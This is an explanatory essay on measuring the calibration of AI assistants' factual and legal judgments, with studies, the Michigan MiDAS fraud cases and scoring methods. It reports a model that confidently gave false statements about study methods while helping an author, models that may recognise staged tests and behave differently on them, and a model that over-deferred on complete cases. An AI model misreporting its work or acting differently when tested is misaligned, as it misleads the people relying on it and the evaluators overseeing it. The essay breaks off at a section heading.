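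One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. This near tie hides a difference, because the volunteer got 70.5% of the answers right and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7%. If each had simply stated their own overall accuracy every time, the volunteer would have scored about 0.208 and the model about 0.143. The volunteer was therefore much better at telling which answers were likely to be wrong. (It was only one volunteer.)

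A quarter of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On these, the better models tended to fall back to 25%, so they can recognise their own ignorance when the question makes it obvious.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a test closer to the billing assistant's job. Sánchez wrote a set of financial and insurance documents and 41 questions that require linking facts from several of them. Six models searched the files with ordinary software tools. They answered between 83% and 89% of the questions correctly when only the relevant documents were present, and between 68% and 81% when the whole collection was.

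GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident in both settings. With only the relevant documents, it gave every answer a confidence of at least 90%, averaging 98.5%, but 82.9% of its answers were correct. Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated. With the same documents, its answers given at least 90% confidence averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were correct. With the full collection, it became mildly overconfident, averaging 93.5% confidence with 88.9% correct.

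Sánchez warns that these figures depend on his automatic grader, which sometimes rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Across the full collection, the models gave at least 80% confidence to 72% of the answers marked wrong. Under a provisional rescoring, that share fell to about 50%. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent overconfidence may therefore be due to grading errors. The sample is also small, and each model answered the same 41 questions three times, which provides less information than answering 123 different questions once.

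He also reports that Claude Fable 5, while helping him write the paper, gave him accurate tables of results along with three false statements about how the study worked, all in the same confident tone. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to score each claim separately. The billing assistant, for example, could be right about the 45 minutes and invent an explanation for the other 15.

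Calibration has been worse when models check other people's claims, at least with older models. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) found an ECE of 23.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. A method that uses the model's internal certainty and the consistency of its reasoning reduced this to 12.9.

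Training can help more. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to state the probability that its answer was wrong. To estimate that probability for training, they sampled several answers to each question, measured how much the answers varied, and used questions with known answers to convert the variation into a probability of error. The model's ECE fell from 42 points to 7.2 on general knowledge questions, and from 32 to 3 on school mathematics problems that were not part of the training.

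They also tried rewarding the model directly for a good Brier score. This reduced the ECE to 15.7 points on general knowledge but left it at 33 on the mathematics problems, about where it started. Good calibration on one kind of question is weak evidence of good calibration on another. A clinic would have to test its assistant on billing claims, and both training methods would need claims that somebody had already checked.

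### Noticing that a fact is missing

Missing facts are rarely as obvious in a case file as in a question about a kiosk. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems notice when a file lacks a fact they need. The Stanford researchers worked with Colorado's labour department, which gave them its training materials for staff who decide unemployment insurance claims. The researchers wrote 250 questions and withheld decisive facts from 56% of them. The correct response to an incomplete case was "inconclusive".

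In one example, a worker quit within a week after her employer cut her pay from $35 to $25 an hour. Under the Colorado guidance, her eligibility depends on whether the cut was unreasonable and whether she objected to it. The description leaves out whether she objected, so a careful official would ask.

The researchers first gave four systems the same legal materials and a standard prompt asking for a clear determination. They then gave three of the systems stronger instructions, which included checking each legal requirement and answering "inconclusive" if critical information was missing.

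| System | Complete cases correct, standard prompt | Incomplete cases deferred, standard prompt | Complete cases correct, stronger instructions | Incomplete cases deferred, stronger instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | Not tested | Not tested |

With the standard prompt, the systems deferred on an average of about 15% of incomplete cases. Their errors were also lopsided, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 declaring the claimant ineligible in 68% of incomplete cases even though none contained a disqualifying fact. Stronger instructions made GPT 5.2 defer much more often, but it also began to defer in cases where it had all the information it needed.

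The researchers' own method, SPEC, first retrieves the relevant law and guidance. One language model call then lists the requirements. A second checks each requirement against the facts and either quotes the passage that satisfies it or marks it as unaddressed. A third reviews this work and can overturn it. The system decides the case only if no critical gap remains, and otherwise names the missing facts. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, SPEC got 89% of both the complete and the incomplete cases right.

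Using separate stages seems to help. When a single call did all three jobs, deferral on incomplete cases fell to 75%. Adding instructions about missing facts to other common prompting methods raised deferral to 84–96%, but accuracy on complete cases was only 50–74%.

SPEC's advantage depends partly on the mix of cases. Afane and colleagues cite a study in which real officials sought more facts in 87% of claims, and suggest that SPEC's gains would probably be greater in practice. That seems right when SPEC is compared with systems given the standard prompt. But if 87% of cases were incomplete, and accuracy on complete and incomplete cases stayed the same, GPT 5.2 with stronger instructions would get about 87% right overall. It would then be only two points behind SPEC, compared with nine in the test, because its excessive caution leads to fewer errors when most files are incomplete.

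The study shows that these systems often failed to notice missing facts, and that a checklist largely fixed this in written cases. It does not measure calibration, because it scored decisions to defer rather than stated probabilities. An assistant that put the worker's chance of being eligible at 55% would score the same as one that put it at 95% if both answered "inconclusive". Eligibility is also partly a classification, since somebody must judge whether the pay cut was "unreasonable". Real files are messier too, as Afane and colleagues acknowledge, because they contain conflicting accounts and people disagree about which facts matter.

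Models have similar trouble when they lack the relevant law. In *CALRK-Bench*, Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026) asked models which statute, if any, they still needed to answer a question about Korean law. When GPT-5 already had every necessary provision, it was right in 89% to 97% of cases, depending on its reasoning setting. When it had none, it was right in about 75%. Even 75% is much better than the deferral rates in Colorado, perhaps because the question itself suggested that something might be missing.

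### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to identify unemployment insurance fraud and impose penalties. The state later reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), MiDAS had decided 40,195 of these by itself, and the review reversed 85% of those. An investigator had been involved in the other 22,589, and the review reversed 44% of them, bringing the total to roughly 44,000 reversals. The often-quoted error rate of 93%, which appears in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), came from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

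One cause was a poor inference from averaged wages. Suppose a man earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses his job, and claims benefits for the remaining seven. His wages average $600 a week over all 13 weeks, so he appears to have worked while claiming to be unemployed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases with staff involvement, attributes 72% of reversals to this averaging. Another 15% came after the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new.

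Grant Bauserman was one of those accused. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it concluded that he had been eligible for his benefits and had not misled it or concealed anything, and it later returned the money. He became a lead plaintiff in a class action against the agency. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the case ended in a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. Many of the plaintiffs had lost wages or homes.

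MiDAS was a conventional program, not a language model, and these reports give no probabilities for its findings. If it had assigned a 90% probability to each finding it made alone, its calibration error, measured against the review's results, would have been 75 percentage points.

However, the reference answers were imperfect. In cases that depended on averaged wages, the agency reversed the finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and it says employers often did not. A reversal therefore did not necessarily show that the claimant was innocent, only that the evidence did not support the accusation. The 85% is a good measure of how many findings the agency could not defend, but only a rough one of how many were false.

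### Claims about knowledge and intent

The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. So MiDAS was often right about the overpayment but wrong about the person's intent. A test that scored only its findings of overpayment would have greatly overstated its accuracy.

Intent is also much harder to score, because no record directly shows what the manager believed about the tariff. A court would infer her belief from her emails, conduct and testimony, and she would have an obvious reason to present herself well. If the assistant has read the same emails, comparing its probability with the court's finding mostly measures whether two readers of the same evidence agree, and both could be wrong. Scoring the assistant against a panel's votes would have the same weakness.

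One partial solution is to score a claim about the evidence instead. An auditor with access to the manager's messages could check, for example, whether she wrote to someone before March that notes do not count. This is a different claim from one about what she believed, because she could have believed that notes do not count without writing it down, or written it and later changed her mind.

A better test would withhold some of the evidence from the assistant and use it to determine the reference answer. The tester could provide the manager's emails up to February, ask how likely it is that she believed notes did not count, and then compare the answer with a March message in which she explained the practice to a colleague. But managers who explain themselves in writing may be unusual, perhaps because they think they have nothing to hide. Good calibration on them would not guarantee good calibration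 on other managers.

### Staged cases

In an invented case, the author can decide what the manager believed, which avoids the problem of checking intent. Sánchez could know the answer to every question about his documents for the same reason. The drawback is that a model may recognise the test. The 2025 whistleblowing study checked for this, but Afane and colleagues did not.

A model that recognises a test could give distorted probabilities even if it is trying to be accurate. A file written to test fraud detection probably contains fraud, and a strange email in it was probably included deliberately. A model that reasons this way could be well calibrated on staged files but badly overconfident at a real clinic, where most strange emails have nothing to do with fraud.

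The same can happen without any recognition if the mix of cases in the test differs from the mix in real use. Suppose a billing pattern appears in 90% of fraudulent files and 10% of honest ones. If half the files in a test are fraudulent, a file with the pattern has a 90% chance of being fraudulent. If only 2% are, as might be the case at real clinics, the chance is about 16%. An assistant that learned from the test to say 90% would be wrong about most of the clinics it accused.

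Testers can reduce both problems by including many innocent files, some of them odd-looking, in realistic proportions. They can also use real files from closed audits with the outcome removed, which contain the ordinary mess that invented files lack. However, the outcomes of well-known cases may be in the model's training data.

### Accusations that nobody follows up

Most claims that a deployed assistant makes about real clinics never get a reference answer. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period. The state eventually reviewed all of the other 62,784, after years of criticism. Without that review, anyone scoring MiDAS would have had outcomes for about 7% of its cases.

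Counting the unappealed findings as correct would have been a serious mistake. Teddy Broe did not contest his at first because, he said, the agency had sent its notices to an online account he no longer used. The agency charged him more than $8,000 in penalties and interest and took his tax refunds before reversing itself.

The cases that get answers can also be unrepresentative. Suppose the assistant gives each of 1,000 claims an 80% chance of being false, and the insurer investigates the 100 that look most suspicious. If 90 of those are false, the assistant seems underconfident. But if only half of the other 900 are false, then 540 of the 1,000 are false, and the assistant is overconfident by 26 percentage points. Appeals can bias the results in the opposite direction, because people who are innocent and can prove it have more reason to appeal.

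The remedy is to audit a random sample of the assistant's claims, including those it gave a low probability. Otherwise nobody learns about the frauds it considered and dismissed. An insurer may resist paying investigators to examine bills that look fine, but without a random sample it can measure the assistant's calibration only on the cases somebody chose to pursue.

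## Testing calibration on the classification

To test the assistant's confidence that the tariff's 60 minutes exclude notes, a tester has to supply the facts, ask only for the classification, and choose a reference answer to score it against. Depending on the reference answer, the score can measure whether the assistant is right about the law, can predict a court's ruling, or agrees with other people.

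### Giving the assistant the facts

The test should start from a description that both the insurer's investigator and the clinic's lawyer would accept, such as "The clinician was with the patient from 10:00 to 10:45 and wrote notes about the appointment until 11:00. The clinic billed the 60-minute item." The tester tells the assistant to treat this as established, attaches the tariff and any guidance, and asks how likely it is that the claim was false under the tariff. Asking about one element at a time is better, so that doubts about the manager don't affect the answer.

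A model may not accept the facts as described, however. It could assign some probability to the notes having really taken five minutes, which would raise its answer. One check is to ask the model which facts its answer depends on and look for any that aren't in the description, although a model's account of its own reasoning isn't always reliable.

Sample size is a bigger problem than it was for the facts. If the insurer receives 10,000 claims like this one, they raise 10,000 questions about minutes but only one about the tariff. An assistant that gives 90% to one reading of the tariff will be right on all 10,000 claims or wrong on all of them, and either result is little evidence of how far to trust its other 90% answers. A proper test needs many different questions of interpretation, which in practice have to come from other tariffs, statutes and courts. The assistant's calibration on those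 may not carry over to the clinic's tariff.

### What each reference answer measures

| Reference answer | What the score measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that plainly settles the question | Correctness | It covers only questions with clear answers |
| A later court ruling | Prediction of that court | Few disputes reach a court |
| A ruling by the highest court | Prediction of the highest court | Very few disputes get that far |
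| The majority view of an expert panel | Agreement with the panel | The majority can be wrong, and dissent disappears |
| The panel's vote distribution | Prediction of how the panel divides | It takes many voters, who may share a bias |

A court ruling also measures correctness if it reveals what the law already was, as Dworkin thought rulings normally do.

The same answer can score well on one row and badly on another. Suppose seven judges hear the clinic's case and five of them find the claim false. One assistant had answered 71% and another 99%. The second assistant has the better Brier score against the majority ruling, 0.0001 compared with 0.084, but its answer is 28 percentage points from the actual vote share, which the first assistant matched almost exactly. Which assistant was better calibrated depends on whether the question was "Will the court find the claim false?" or "What share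 of the judges will?"

### Plain legal errors

Some classification mistakes are wrong on any theory of law. Suppose the old tariff stated that notes count, and the insurer changed this from 1 January 2026. An assistant that judges a claim from December 2025 by the new wording has used the wrong rule.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* that language models often do this. They collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half citing the Civil Code, which took effect in 2021, and half citing the statutes it replaced. The law in force at the time of the events normally governs, so a court in 2023 may have to apply the older law to a guarantee given in 2016. The versions can differ in substance. Under the Code, the children of a dead brother or sister can inherit in their parent's place, while the earlier law gave this right only to the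 descendants of a dead child.

The models read the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and named the provisions that applied and the version of each. Each model's score was the number of provisions it got right, including the version, divided by the total number named by the model, the court or both. All nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored above 70% on cases under the new law and below 25% on cases under the old law. In most of the errors, the model applied the new Code where an earlier statute governed.

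Missing legal knowledge explains little of this. When shown a provision and asked which of two statutes it came from, the models were right at least 88% of the time. They also scored above 80% on a short test about when the Code applies to earlier events. A reminder to consider the timing of events and whether the law applies retroactively raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 13% to about 50%. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose much less, from under 3% to between 10% and 13%.

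The reference answers are the provisions judges cited. Judges sometimes cite the wrong one, but these errors could hardly produce a gap this large. A more serious limit is that the study covers one country just after it rewrote most of its civil law. Models may do better where a statute changes one clause at a time, or they may do worse because a small change is easier to miss.

Huang and colleagues scored the models' answers rather than stated probabilities, so the study does not measure calibration. In the four models that they ran themselves, the reminders raised accuracy and also made the models less certain of the next word at points where they were discussing which version applied. This is only a hint about the models' confidence in their legal conclusions, because certainty about the next word is a different quantity.

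Questions like these have clear answers, so testers can use the Brier score and the ECE just as they do for facts. An assistant that is 95% confident in a reading based on the wrong version of the tariff is overconfident in the ordinary sense. Testers should also include open questions and score them separately.

### Agreement with legal experts

A new law may have no court rulings to score a model against, so its judgments have to be compared with expert opinion. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested whether models agree with legal experts about compliance with the EU's AI Act. A language model wrote 120 extracts from the technical documentation of fictional high-risk AI systems, such as a tool for scoring loan applicants. The six experts were lawyers, law graduates and law students who specialised in regulation. Three of them read each extract and rated the probability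 that the system complied with a given article of the Act, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

The raters' agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Two raters with opposite biases caused much of the disagreement, and without them alpha rises to 0.786. This suggests that some of the disagreement came from how strict the raters were in general rather than from uncertainty about particular extracts. But the three ratings for one extract about credit scoring were 1, 5 and 5.

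Of the ten models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts. Its ratings were within one point of the expert median on all but seven extracts, and its agreement with the median was 0.863 on weighted kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. OpenAI's o3 mini was furthest from the experts. It rated compliance higher than the median expert did on 54% of extracts and lower on only 2%, so it would be a poor choice for finding violations.

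The 0.863 and 0.651 figures are different statistics, and the median of three ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro agrees with the experts better than they agree with each other. The median also hides dissent. One extract was rated 1, 5 and 5, which gives a median of 5. A model would get full marks for answering 5, even though one of the three experts thought compliance very unlikely, and would be two points off if it answered 3 because it judged the question open.

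Simple agreement rates can be even more misleading. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study based on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, three annotators recorded whether each step of a legal analysis was present. They agreed 97% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, was only 0.14. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

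κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With these figures, the annotators would have agreed by chance about 96.5% of the time, presumably because nearly every step was present. The study treats the low kappa as an artefact of this lack of variety, which seems right. For the same reason, the 97% agreement is weak evidence that the annotators would agree on a harder set. If 98% of a clinic's bills are plainly lawful, two experts could agree on nearly all of them and still disagree about every doubtful one. For an assistant that raises alarms, the figure that matters is their agreement on the doubtful bills.

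Experts are expensive, so researchers increasingly use models to grade legal answers. In *LexRubric* (2026), a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters applied a scoring guide to other models' legal answers and agreed with human experts on 79% of the items, with a kappa of 0.589. In the human rights study, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the annotators' consensus on whether a step was present 96% to 98% of the time, but their ratings of how thoroughly a model had carried out the step correlated only weakly with the annotators', at 0.16 to 0.33.

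These studies are about marking legal analysis rather than deciding whether someone broke a rule, but they give a tester little reason to replace the experts with a second model. If similar training has biased both models towards the same reading of the tariff, their answers will match whether or not experts accept that reading.

### When honest doubt looks like miscalibration

If a panel is divided, scoring against its majority view can penalise a model for describing the division accurately. Suppose a test contains 100 tariff questions, and on each one 60 out of 100 experts say that the claim is false. A model that reports this split accurately answers "false" with 60% confidence every time. Its answer always matches the majority view, so it is scored as 100% accurate and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 40 percentage points. To reduce that error to zero, it would have to report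 100% confidence.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed the same effect with real votes. For each pair of sentences in the dataset it used, 100 people had judged whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. The pairs were chosen because a smaller panel had disagreed about them. An imaginary "oracle" that always states the exact vote shares had an ECE of 25 points. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, had an ECE of 14 points, so it appeared better calibrated than the oracle.

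They conclude that nobody should measure calibration against a majority view when people really disagree. That goes slightly too far, because the ECE is a valid measure of confidence about what the majority will say. Someone who knows that 60 of the 100 experts will say "false" should be certain that the majority will say it. The oracle's 60% is instead the share of experts who will say it. The score is misleading when the tester asks for one of these and marks the answer as if it were the other.

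For the first question, Baan and colleagues propose a measure called DistCE, the distance between the model's probabilities and the vote shares:

DistCE = ½ × Σ |p_c − v_c|

Here p_c is the probability the model assigns to answer c, and v_c is the share of people who chose it. With two answers, the distance is the gap between the model's probability and the vote share. If a model assigns 90% to an answer that five of seven judges chose, the distance is about 19 points.

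Even a good model won't match the human votes exactly, so its distance from them should be compared with a baseline. Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each pair and treated them as a prediction of all 100. RoBERTa's errors were often far larger than those of these small human panels. The comparison slightly favors the panels, because their 20 votes are among the 100 being predicted, but this advantage is too small to explain the difference.

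### How judges vote on human rights cases

*Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu et al., 2024) applied both measures to real judges. The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a country has violated articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. Its judgments set out the facts in a separate section and usually record how many judges voted each way. The researchers could therefore give a model the facts and the articles the applicant relied on, and ask only which of those articles the country had violated.

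The data covered about 11,000 cases. Many applicants relied on several articles, so there were 17,604 case-article pairs, and the judges split on about 7% of these pairs. The model was LegalBERT, a small language model from 2020 that the researchers trained further on the court's earlier cases. Current models are far more capable, so LegalBERT's accuracy is mostly of historical interest. The behaviour of the two measures still matters because it follows largely from how they work.

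LegalBERT was badly overconfident, and Xu and colleagues corrected this with *temperature scaling*. A classifier gives each answer a raw score and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, the temperature, before the conversion. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer to an even split without changing which answer is most likely. The researchers chose the temperature using a separate set of cases, and in one of their plots it was 5.5. With two possible answers, a temperature of 5.5 turns 98% into 67% and 99.9% into 78%.

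These were the results on the test cases, in percentage points:

| Judges' vote | Pairs | ECE before scaling | ECE after | Distance from votes before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 1,463 | 23.3 | 3.0 | 25.1 | 37.2 |
| Split | 112 | 29.9 | 8.0 | 41.0 | 28.3 |
| All | 1,575 | 23.8 | 3.0 | 26.2 | 36.6 |

Scaling almost eliminated the ECE, yet it moved the model's probabilities further from the judges' votes on average. Both can happen, for example, in a simplified case where a model is right 75% of the time, always states 98% confidence, and is scored only on unanimous votes. Its ECE is 23 points. Its distance from the vote is 2 points when it is right and 98 when it is wrong, which averages 26. If scaling lowers its confidence to 75%, its ECE falls to zero, but the distance becomes 25 points when it is right and 75 when it is wrong, which averages 37.5. Both averages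 are close to the real ones.

The rise in distance is therefore not good evidence that scaling made the model's probabilities less accurate. When the vote is unanimous, somebody who is 75% sure which way the judges went will get a better distance on average by saying 100%. Baan and colleagues describe DistCE as a proper scoring rule, meaning one that rewards honest probabilities. That is true for a forecaster who knows how the judges will divide, but not for one who is unsure which way a unanimous court will go. Scaling improves the result if the gaps are squared, as they are in the Brier score. In the simplified example, the average squared gap falls from 0.24 to 0.19 after scaling.

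On split votes the distance fell from 41 points to 28, but Xu and colleagues warn against reading this as an improvement. They suspect that the temperature was so high that it pushed most answers towards 50%, which is never very far from a split vote. The scaled model's probabilities also closely matched the votes in fewer cases.

A rough calculation can test their suspicion. A single judge dissented in about 60% of the split votes in seven-judge chambers. If the rest divide equally between 5–2 and 4–3, a model that always answers 50% will differ from the vote shares by 27 points on average. That is slightly better than the scaled model's result, and it requires no knowledge of law.

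Xu and colleagues also tried training the model on the judges' vote shares instead of the outcomes. This barely helped, reducing the overall distance from 26.2 to 25.8. Split cases were harder for the model than unanimous ones, but among split cases, difficulty was almost unrelated to how divided the judges were.

Votes are also an imperfect guide to how open a legal question is. Xu and colleagues found more division when the country accused was an established democracy, and they cite earlier research showing that judges dissent more often when the court finds against their own country. A 6–1 vote may therefore have more to do with the dissenting judge than with any ambiguity in the Convention. A vote can also be unanimous when the judges are unsure, because seven judges who each think a violation 60% likely may all vote to find one.

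The facts in these cases are not perfectly neutral either. Court staff write them up for publication with the ruling, so the wording may lean towards the outcome, and a model could score well by using the tone as a clue. A tester who takes facts from judgments should have someone check the wording for this bias.

### Rulings that nobody asked for

Even a tester who wants to predict court rulings has to choose which court to predict. Most cases at the European Court of Human Rights go to a seven-judge Chamber. A few go on to the 17-judge Grand Chamber, whose decision is final and sometimes differs from the Chamber's. A Chamber ruling that nobody takes further is binding, but we don't know how the Grand Chamber would have ruled.

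Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, tested how much this matters. They treated the Grand Chamber's rulings on the right to a fair trial as the reference answers and the Chamber's as uncertain. They then trained models in nine ways, which differed only in how they handled the Chamber cases:

- One kept the Chamber's rulings as they were.
- Two left the Chamber cases out, and one of these gave extra weight to Grand Chamber cases that resembled them.
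- One gave each Chamber case the outcome of the most similar Grand Chamber case.
- Five used the votes of the seven judges, for example by averaging them, by counting a single vote for a violation as enough, or by keeping only unanimous cases.

The resulting models behaved very differently. For one ordinary case, the average prediction of a violation was 0.93 when one vote had been enough and 0.02 when the training used only unanimous cases. Steging and Zbiegień looked for something unusual in the case that might explain the difference but found nothing clear.

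The accuracy scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On Grand Chamber cases, models trained on unaltered Chamber rulings averaged −5, while those trained only on Grand Chamber cases averaged 19, or 23 with the extra weighting. On Chamber cases, the models trained on Chamber rulings did better, averaging 14, while those trained only on Grand Chamber cases averaged 0, or 1 with the weighting.

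These numbers don't reliably show which labelling option is best, as Steging and Zbiegień say themselves. The test set had only 34 Grand Chamber cases, and scores for models trained in the same way on different samples had a standard deviation of 20 points around the average of 19. All the models were also weak, and relabelling the examples may have an unusually large effect on a model that has learned little about fair trials. The experiment does show that the choice of labels can drastically change a model's predictions, and that each option relies on an assumption nobody can verify.

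Steging and Zbiegień distinguish this problem, which they call label indeterminacy, from indeterminate law. A label is indeterminate when nobody can know what a court would have decided, for instance because the parties settled. Either kind of indeterminacy can occur without the other. The law is perfectly clear about billing a 20-minute appointment as an hour, but if the insurer settles the dispute, no court will ever rule on it. If the highest court rules on notes, the label is known, even though the law may have been open until that day.

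For the billing assistant, indeterminate labels are probably the more common problem, since so few bills reach a tribunal. If testers treated the insurer's unchallenged decisions as correct, the test would measure how well the assistant predicts those decisions.

### Votes on everyday moral questions

No court can settle a moral question the way a highest court settles a legal one, so researchers have mostly used votes. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) contains 32,766 anecdotes from AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, the writer shut the door on a salesman before he could speak, and all seven voters blamed the salesman. The dataset has about 627,000 votes in total and includes both the vote distribution and the most popular answer for each anecdote.

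They noticed that a model's answer of 50% is ambiguous. It can mean an even chance that everyone will blame the writer, or certainty that half of them will. So they had the model predict a range of possible vote shares instead of a single probability. A narrow range around half then predicts a divided community, while a wide range means the prediction is uncertain. The same change would help with the tariff, where 50% could mean that the assistant hasn't understood the wording or that it predicts an even split among experts.

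They also devised a way to estimate the best possible score. Even a perfect estimate of how the whole community leans would not predict which members happen to vote. This matters because half of the anecdotes had eight votes or fewer. If a community is evenly divided, eight random voters will still split 6–2 or more unevenly about 29% of the time, so some anecdotes that look fairly clear are really contested.

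Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, later tested more recent models on posts from the same forum. Because the models had probably been trained on much of the forum, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite each post in neutral language, then discarded every post that it could still identify as coming from there. This left 7% of the posts, or 1,618 dilemmas with about 32 votes each. The researchers asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had voted on it, and compared the model's share of "acceptable" answers with the voters' share.

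The GPT models were closest to the human votes, with an average gap of 25 percentage points, while Claude models averaged 28. The gap was small where people nearly all agreed. In the most contested dilemmas, it grew to about 34 points for the GPT models, which often gave the same answer almost every time, usually "acceptable". Pooling several models' answers reduced the overall gap to 22 points. Telling a model to answer as a forum member of a particular age and gender did not help.

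A model that repeats one answer to a contested dilemma is not necessarily making an error. Russo and colleagues asked for a moral judgment rather than an estimate of the vote, and a person with a settled opinion would also give the same answer 32 times. The gap shows that these models' repeated answers are a poor substitute for a survey. To test whether a model can predict that people will disagree, a tester should ask it what share of them would object.

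Repeated answers can also shift for bad reasons, such as irrelevant text in the prompt. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), researchers added such text to posts from this forum. Qwen3-4B, a small model, assigned a probability of 47% to the verdict that the writer was not at fault without the added text, and between 73% and 79% with it. GPT-4.1 barely moved, from 87% to between 84% and 88%. A tester should run a check like this before comparing a model with any panel, because a score for Qwen3-4B would depend heavily on what else was in the prompt.

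Vote shares also leave out how sure the voters are. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) measures controversy by the minority's share of the votes and estimates certainty separately, from the wording of the comments. Two posts can both split voters 60–40, one because everyone finds it a close call and the other because two camps are each convinced. An assistant that answered 60% would score the same on both.

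The voters are also a problem because they chose to join a forum about blame, can read each other's comments before they vote, and hear only the writer's side. Those who say the writer was wrong may also doubt his account, so voters may not all be judging the same facts. For the 45-minute appointments under the badly drafted clause, a tester could instead give an agreed description to random samples of clinicians and patients and have them vote in private. If 60% of the clinicians and 85% of the patients called the billing wrong, those figures would be the reference answers for the assistant's estimates of each group's view.

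## How judgments of fact and of wrongness influence each other

In experiments with people, the question of wrongdoing often affects their answers about the facts. People who know that a rule is at stake report different features from people who don't, and a verdict that is still forming changes how strong the evidence looks. The tests described so far ask for the facts first and the classification second, as if the question of wrongdoing had no such effect. There is less evidence on language models, and most of it concerns their verdicts.

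### Asking about a feature and asking about a rule

For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues recruited 3,373 people online to label photographs of clothes, meals and dogs, and comments from internet forums. For each kind of item, they wrote a short code that banned three features. The pet code for an apartment building, for example, excluded dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. Each kind had 2,000 items, and 20 people labelled each item in each version of the task.

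One group, which never saw the code, said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a person said yes to any of them. Another group read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer. The two methods should give the same result, because anyone who thinks a dog is large should also think it breaks a rule against large dogs.

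People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and pets, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. The difference was statistically significant for 37.8% of individual meals and 3.5% of comments. Among the meals whose features people disagreed about, it was significant for 63%.

Some of the gap may come from counting a violation whenever a person reports any one of three features. Someone who wrongly reports each feature 5% of the time will report at least one of them about 14% of the time. But people who had read the code also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. They usually reported the features after giving a verdict, and someone who has just judged that a dog breaks no rule would look inconsistent if he then called it large. In a check on part of the data, the order of the questions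 made no significant difference to the verdicts. Knowing about the rule seems to have mattered more than the order.

Another possibility is that the meaning of "large" depends on the setting, such as a park or a small apartment. The study tested this with a third group, who learned the setting but not the rule. Their answers still differed significantly from those of the people who judged the rule. For meals and pets, their answers did not differ significantly from those of the people who knew neither the setting nor the rule.

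Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could hurt somebody. Wrongly calling a dog large only misdescribes it, but wrongly finding that it breaks the code might leave its owner without a home. This explanation fits the direction of the gap, though the experiment did not test it separately.

The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct verdicts. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and reported more violations where people saw none. Accuracy fell about as much as it would from introducing random errors into 20% to 40% of the training labels, or from discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. These were small models that learned the task entirely from such labels, so the figures may not apply to a language model that reads a rule and applies it.

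People could also reasonably disagree about the features. A clinician either left the patient by 10:45 or did not, so sympathy for the clinic can do little to sway someone's judgment of that. Sympathy can much more easily sway whether someone agrees that "the notes were brief" or "the manager kept quiet about it", which is another reason to word factual claims so that an outsider could check them.

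### Whether a side effect was intentional

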